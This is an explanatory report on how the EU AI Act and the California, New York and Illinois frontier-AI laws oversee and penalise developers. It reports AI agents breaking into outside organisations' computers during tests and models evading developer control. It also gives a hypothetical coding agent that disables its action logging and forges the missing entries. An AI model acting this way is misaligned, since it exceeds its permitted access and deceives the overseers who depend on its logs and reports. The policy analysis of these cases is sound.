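The developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. These deadlines are part of the Code, so they do not automatically bind companies that haven't signed it. Those companies must still report without undue delay, and would find it hard to justify taking a month to report a death when signatories have committed to doing so within ten days.

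### Who signed, and what signing is worth

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to the Code. Microsoft and IBM also signed. Anthropic welcomed the Code in July 2025 as consistent with the transparency it already favoured. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the Code could slow European AI if they departed from existing copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

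xAI signed only the safety chapter. It supported that part, but called the copyright rules an overreach and other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation. For its duties on transparency and copyright, therefore, xAI has to show compliance in some other way.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He has a point. For example, the Code normally requires independent evaluators, which Article 55 does not. But the Act's wording is so general that any usable guide would have to add to it. Article 55 also binds Meta whether or not it signs, so Meta may face more legal uncertainty by refusing the Code than it would by signing.

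Signing the Code benefits a developer but does not give it immunity. The developer can rely on the Code to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Only a harmonised standard gives a developer a legal presumption that it complies. Christoph notes that a signatory can also expect more trust from the Commission and fewer requests for information. The Commission must also take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

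The Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act or for obstructing the Commission's use of its powers under it, so breaking the Code is not in itself an offence. But a signatory that ignored its own framework would lose its main evidence of compliance and have to convince the Commission that it was meeting Article 55 in some other way.

The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that has not signed the Code compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office, found that the Office expects them to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Signing is therefore voluntary, but the Commission will still use the Code as the point of comparison for companies that reject it.

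### Powers since August 2026

For the first year, developers faced no penalties for breaching the duties. The AI Office could talk to them but couldn't compel them to do anything. On 2 August 2026, the Office gained the powers in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers under Article 101.

Article 91 lets the Office demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to determine whether the developer complies, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Scientific Panel. The developer must provide access, which may include source code. This power is considerable because outside testers of frontier models usually get only the access the developer chooses to give.

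Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier mentioned recalls in September 2026 when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. "It's not just a set of rules on paper anymore," Regnier said of the Act. A recall would work well if the model runs only on its developer's computers, but would do much less if thousands of people have already downloaded the weights.

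Before it demands such measures, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour without admitting a breach. This is the most direct way the Act provides to make a safety promise legally binding. For instance, if a developer offered to keep a certain safeguard on its internal agents and the Commission accepted, the developer could no longer drop it at will.

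The largest possible fine depends on the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

**maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover**

The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The €15 million figure applies when turnover is below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could face a fine of up to 15% of its turnover, although the Commission has to keep any fine proportionate. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

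The same cap applies to a developer that ignores a formal demand for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access for an evaluation. The percentage is lower than under the EU's main privacy law (4%) or its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (6%). But the Commission imposes these fines itself, while national authorities handle most enforcement of the privacy law, and some of them have been slow and short of staff.

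### How the Commission has used them

The European Commission had indicated that it would start gently. Its preferred first tool is a "technical compliance dialogue", in which its staff and a developer discuss how the developer assesses and reduces risk. The Commission wrote in its published answers to common questions that these talks would continue after August.

The first formal requests for information nevertheless went out on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described two sets of questions. In one, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders and how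 they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen did not name these companies or say how many there were, but she said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the training-data summary or hadn't answered earlier informal questions. A year after the duty to publish a summary began to apply, a good many companies had not met it, even though it is one of the Act's easiest requirements to check, since anyone can see whether a summary is online.

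The Commission called each letter a "Simple request for information". If a company did not answer, the Commission would have to send a further request, and could fine the company only if it ignored that one too. The requests were a mild but prompt use of the new powers. Christoph had argued in May that early, routine requests would show that the Office did not intend to wait for a disaster. The Office's requests were early, but selective rather than routine.

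The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels that the AI Office has opened for information from outside. People who work with a developer can report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool. Firms that build products on a model can complain about its developer through a second channel. The third, a complaint tool for the general public, covers only AI systems that the Office supervises, so a member of the public can use it to complain about a chatbot but not about the model it runs on.

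The whistleblower tool may be the most useful of the three for safety. If a company skips a test or weakens a safeguard on a model that only its staff can use, customers are unlikely to find out, but an employee may know the same day.

The split between models and systems also matters for the draft procedural rules that the Commission published on 12 October 2026. They cover AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company has built on its own model, but not the duties on the models themselves. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that the draft sets out who may see the evidence in a case and how long the Commission has to impose a fine. The basic period is five years, but various investigative steps would restart it, up to a limit of ten. Consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

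The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of most such systems in July 2026. In some respects, the Office's powers over these systems go further than its powers over models. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties until the company cooperates. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, provide for none of these powers. The Office could therefore inspect a developer's Dublin office to investigate a breach of the rules on chatbots, but would have to rely on written requests and access to the model to investigate whether the developer had assessed the risk of losing control of it.

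OpenAI and Anthropic received further requests in the autumn, after AI agents at both companies broke into outside organisations' computers during tests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported the Commission's demand for answers on 12 October. According to Uuk, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

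By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal proceeding against any developer under the rules for general-purpose models. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Such a case might not succeed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, because the Act exempts research but Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development.

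Four months without a formal case is not slow by the Commission's standards. Its rules for the largest online platforms began to apply in August 2023, and it opened proceedings against X within months. But according to Christoph, none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

Critics doubt the Office can do all this. Christoph calls it "significantly underresourced" and says the unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small. A report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation that also signed the open letter on enforcement, recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

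Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The safety unit is a better comparison than the whole Office with the 160 staff that Pour Demain wants, because the 140 includes people who work on other things, such as promoting AI in European industry. The unit is about a quarter of the recommended size, although other units also do some of the supervision and the target is for 2030.

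The unit's workload is also growing. In mid-2025, 33 models were above the compute threshold, fewer than one for each person now in the unit. If the Centre for the Governance of AI's forecast for the end of 2028 is right, a unit of 40 would have roughly three to eight models per person. The burden would be lighter than this ratio suggests, because not all of those models will be on sale in Europe and one developer's models often share a framework. But the July amendment also gave the Office responsibility for many AI systems, including those built into the largest online platforms.

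The Office can call for help on the Scientific Panel, outside evaluators and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist it has appointed as its lead scientific adviser. The EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support. But few people are qualified to test frontier models, and AI companies want to hire them too.

EU legislators seem to have taken the criticism seriously. The July amendment requires that the Office receive "adequate resources" for enforcement, and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. But this requirement is subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any particular number of posts.

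How much the shortage matters depends on what the Office tries to do. Its present staff questioned more than 30 companies within weeks of gaining the power to do so. A unit of 40 can also read safety frameworks and follow up weak answers. Evaluating a frontier model against its developer's own claims is much harder, and the Commission has not yet announced any such evaluation under Article 92.

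## How do US states hold developers to their own safety frameworks?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and penalises them for breaking it. These laws leave the content of the framework almost entirely to the developer. The EU's AI Office can object that a framework is too weak to satisfy Article 55 of the AI Act, but state officials have no comparable standard to apply. Legislators in California and New York first tried to pass stricter laws, but both governors objected.

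### The bill California's governor vetoed

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

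Its strongest provision would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would have judged the risk first, but the Attorney General could have challenged that judgement in court.

The bill passed the legislature against heavy opposition. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that it applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether people would use the model in high-risk settings (Xinhua, 2026, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*).

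That objection makes sense for a large model that only drafts emails. It is less convincing for the harms SB 1047 was about, since a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is dangerous in any setting. Newsom also later signed SB 53, which selects models by size too. He probably objected mainly to how much SB 1047 demanded of developers.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations. In its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists what legislators removed to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.

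Anthropic, AI safety groups and labour organisations supported the bill. Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

### Who SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and other later training. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, so some duties can apply before the model is finished.

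Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. For example, if a start-up trains a frontier model in 2026 and has revenue of $300 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026, it doesn't count as a large developer until January 2027.

Under SB 53, smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents, follow the whistleblower rules and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the section on civil penalties mentions only large developers, so the law doesn't let the state fine a smaller one for failing to report an incident.

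The law deals only with catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
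- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The law also does not cover harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, or from the federal government's lawful activities. The definition leaves out political manipulation, which developers must cover under the EU's Code of Practice.

### What developers must publish

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten matters:

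1. using national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting capability thresholds and testing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards in response to the results;
4. reviewing those results and safeguards before release or extensive internal use;
5. using outside evaluators;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights;
8. finding and responding to critical safety incidents;
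9. making sure that its staff follow the framework;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that get round oversight.

Companies' voluntary frameworks already covered most of these subjects. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. A developer must set thresholds, for instance, but the state doesn't decide how dangerous a model must be to reach one. A company could also describe a weak approach to outside testing and still have addressed the fifth item.

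SB 53 requires developers' frameworks to address smaller disasters than some companies had planned for. For example, an accident that killed 200 people would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but California counts it as catastrophic.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must also publish a transparency report. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. Developers can include this information in a system card, which many already publish with a new model.

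A developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A developer doesn't need a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office accepts the summaries through a secure portal described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments, which would have let outsiders compare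 them with the developers' frameworks.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53's section on penalties makes a large developer liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Before the law took effect, anyone suing a company over a broken safety promise would have had to rely on another law, for example by showing that the promise had misled consumers. Under SB 53, the Attorney General has to show only that the company promised something in its framework and didn't do it.

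Suppose Heron, the fictional OpenAI model that gave novices too much help with biology, took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and the procedures OpenAI followed are part of its framework under SB 53. OpenAI would violate the law if it released Heron without preparing the required Safeguards Report, even if nobody ever misused the model. But if the chief executive read the report and overruled the safety advisers, that decision alone would not be a violation, because the framework allows it.

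A dispute about the safeguards themselves would be harder to settle. OpenAI promises that its safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and one of Heron's caught only six in ten attempts to get past the refusals. The Attorney General could argue that this was not sufficient, but OpenAI could reply that its framework leaves that judgement to its own leadership.

The law therefore makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. A company that promises to block 95% of dangerous requests is in breach if its model blocks 90%, but it could hardly breach a statement that it "may consider" pausing development. Stelling and colleagues found this kind of phrase in most of the frameworks they studied, before any state could enforce them. SB 53 does not reward companies for being specific, though their frameworks must still cover all ten matters and critics can point out where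 they are evasive.

A developer can also avoid breaking its framework by changing it first. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not define "material", require anyone's approval or set a standard for the justification. The published framework could also be out of date for up to a month. Signatories to the EU's Code have five business days to send a new version to the AI Office, but they don't have to publish it then.

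SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. A large developer that breaks its framework and then announces that it has complied could therefore commit a second violation. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too.

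**Tampering with or stealing a model.** This part covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under this part unless the theft led to someone being injured or killed. Under the EU's Code, a signatory would have to report the same theft within five days.

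**A catastrophe.** The second part is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". An AI-assisted biological attack that killed hundreds of people would qualify. It is less clear whether an attack that could have killed hundreds but injured only three would qualify, because the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is in the definition of catastrophic risk, while this part refers only to "harm".

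The third part is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". This would cover an agent that escaped its developer's computers and killed or injured a patient by disrupting a hospital's equipment, but not an escaped agent that only stole data or damaged a company's systems.

**Deception of the developer.** The last part applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

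Suppose a developer's coding agent switches off the software that logs its actions and forges the missing entries. If this happens during ordinary work, the developer must decide whether it reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If it happens in a test of whether the agent will deceive its overseers, the developer doesn't have to report it. This exception covers only tests designed to produce deception, so unexpected deception in a test of something else, such as hacking skill, could still be reportable.

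The exception is sensible because developers should be free to look for deception without filing a report each time they find it. But the other limits exclude many of the events that would give the most useful warning. According to the Assembly committee, one late change to the bill restricted some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. Pho reports that California found that even the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold.

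The reports are exempt from the public-records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

### Protection for employees

The Attorney General can punish a breach of a framework only after learning of it, and the developer's staff are the people most likely to know. SB 53 prohibits developers from silencing or retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, among others. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates and share the reports with directors every quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing in a report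 does not receive it.

If a case goes to court, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the company's action, such as a dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This heavy burden gives covered employees strong protection.

Few people qualify for California's whistleblower protections, however, because they cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who notices that a colleague has skipped a safety test may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards, and the committee's list of changes includes the removal of contractors.

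"Illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of the law, and breaking a safety framework is a breach of SB 53. The engineer could therefore report the skipped test with legal protection if the framework required that test. The protection is missing when an engineer without safety duties reports a serious danger that breaks no rule, for example because the company never promised to test for it.

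### What a violation costs

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in just over $500 million, and 0.0025% for one that takes in $40 billion. The EU could fine the larger developer up to $1.2 billion. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, so the total might be higher if a company broke several promises or broke one repeatedly. But even a hundred maximum penalties would be only 0.25% of the larger developer's annual revenue.

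A rich company could treat a fine of this size as a cost of doing business, particularly if keeping a promise would delay an important model. SB 53 also doesn't give the state power to halt a release or recall a model on its own. The law probably has more effect through publicity. A California lawsuit accusing a developer of breaking its own safety rules could worry customers and investors far more than the fine, but the state would have to discover the breach and be willing to sue.

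### New York's version

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. Its original text, available in the legal database CounselStack, barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". SB 1047 contained a similar ban.

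Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the entire law with one modelled on California's. The new version does not ban risky releases. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final law has lower fines than the original proposal and, unlike earlier drafts, no outside audits or whistleblower protections.

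The new text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) takes most of its definitions from SB 53 almost word for word, including all four parts of the definition of a critical safety incident. But it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days. The 72 hours start once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion.

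New York also set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must register with the office every two years, disclose their main owners and pay a share of its costs. A developer may not build or operate a frontier model in the state without registering, but the law gives the office no grounds for refusing a registration because a model is unsafe. The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the costs.

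The office's power to write rules may prove more important. It can consider requiring developers to report or publish more, such as information about what happened after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53. In September 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that Governor Hochul had suggested the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". That would probably need new legislation, because the office can only write rules that add reporting and publication requirements or implement the law's existing provisions, none of which requires a way to shut a model down.

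New York prepared in the autumn for the law to take effect on 1 January 2027. The office opened registration on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Illinois adds an audit

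Illinois was the third state to pass such a law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

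The table compares the three laws.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| **Coverage** | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities | Same thresholds as California |
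| **Framework** | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten matters | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten | Describes how the developer "approaches" the same ten |
| **Incident reports** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule |
| **Audit** | None | None | Annual, by an independent third party |
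| **Whistleblower rules** | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| **Registration** | None | Every two years | Every year |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney General; office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and writes rules | Attorney General, who receives reports together with the state's emergency management agency |

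Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents at the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking.

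The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. Failing to have an audit is itself a violation.

An auditor could find problems that California officials might never learn about. If OpenAI had skipped Heron's Safeguards Report, the auditor would probably notice. If the chief executive had overruled the safety advisers, the auditor could record the decision under internal controls, even though the framework allowed it.

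But the auditor checks compliance, mostly by comparing what the developer did with what it had promised, so a developer with an undemanding framework could follow it perfectly and receive a good report. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient to keep the client, despite the ban on fees that depend on the result. The usefulness of the audits will depend heavily on who carries them out.

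California has begun to regulate auditors, although SB 53 as enacted requires no audit. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which requires a state register of AI auditors by 2029 and will bar unregistered people from conducting certain audits. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) compares the two laws with similar schemes in Connecticut and Virginia. OpenAI supported both California laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international auditing standards were still developing and a Californian system could add to fragmentation.

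California's rules may change further. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of the models and companies the law covers. Only the legislature can make those updates, although an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

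### One standard or a patchwork?

Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "a de facto national compliance standard" because the leading developers operate in all three states and nationwide. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork" of state laws.

The first description is closer for the framework itself. The same ten matters apply in every state, so a developer can write a single document, as long as it includes the detail that New York requires. The developer can also adopt a 72-hour deadline everywhere and publish its Illinois audit nationwide, so that in practice it follows the strictest state's rule on each point.

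Enforcement is less uniform. Three Attorneys General could read the same promise differently, and a company that broke it could face a separate lawsuit in each state. The laws also treat federal rules differently. All three let a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard, if that standard is at least roughly as strict and the state has approved it. But New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also required independent audits.

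## What do the US federal government, China and other countries require?

No US federal statute requires a developer to write a safety framework, test a model or report an incident. The federal government has relied on executive orders, voluntary agreements and, in one case, export controls. China requires companies to register a chatbot before the public can use it, but the checks mostly concern the content of its answers. South Korea has a safety statute with small fines, Japan has a statute without fines, and the United Kingdom tests models with their developers' consent.

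### The federal campaign against state laws

Since 2025, federal politicians have argued mostly about preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. In summer 2025, Congress debated a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. President Trump then pursued the same aim through an executive order of 11 December 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". In it, he directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

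An executive order can't repeal a state law. Preempting one takes an act of Congress, or a rule from an agency that Congress has authorized to make it. The task force can also ask a court to strike down a state law for burdening trade between states. But the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, including pigs raised in other states.

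The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the December order. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is right about presidents but too broad as a general rule about agencies, which can preempt state law within the powers Congress gave them. However, no statute clearly gives any agency that power over AI safety.

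In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which the order could not do. It argued that development crosses state lines and affects national security. Under its recommendations, states could no longer penalise a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its model, but they would keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. The White House opposed creating a new federal AI regulator and preferred to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. If Congress followed the recommendations, it would therefore probably remove the safety duties in California's SB 53 without replacing them with comparable federal duties.

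A group of six senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii has proposed the GUARDRAILS Act, according to a press release from his office. The bill would repeal the December order and bar any federal spending on carrying it out, according to PRIA's summary, *GUARDRAILS Act*.

### What Congress has tried to pass

Some members of both parties have sought a deal in which states give up some power and developers accept federal duties. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption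 of state laws*, 2026).

The first title of the draft *Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers frontier AI. Its definition of acceptable risk mitigation refers to the technology's expected benefits, which suggests that developers would weigh risks against benefits rather than meet a fixed limit on risk. In July, Representative Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its full name includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting". No federal statute currently requires developers to do either.

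Senate negotiators went further in September and discussed a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have asked developers for proof that they were taking those steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state laws. The proposal was closer to SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, than to anything a state has enacted.

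The talks had stalled by 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the midterm elections.

That same day, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, the bill he and Schatz were promoting. This procedure needs no recorded vote but fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner promised to continue but did not expect Congress back until after the elections on 3 November. One objection is very little evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. Still, there was no sign of a vote in the House either, where Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady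 hands" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Senators were also working on a measure that would make the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The elections may have improved the prospects for such bills. In December, Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

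### Arguments for and against a single federal rule

A frontier model is the same product in every state, so there is a good practical case for regulating it nationally. If more states pass their own laws, the risk of conflicting interpretations and separate lawsuits will grow. California's legislature also in effect sets rules for people in Texas, who had no vote on them. Federal weapons scientists and intelligence agencies have knowledge that states lack, so they are better placed than a state emergency office to judge whether a model's advice on nerve agents is dangerous.

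OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* calls for institutions that can evaluate frontier AI and monitor how its capabilities develop, and accepts that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

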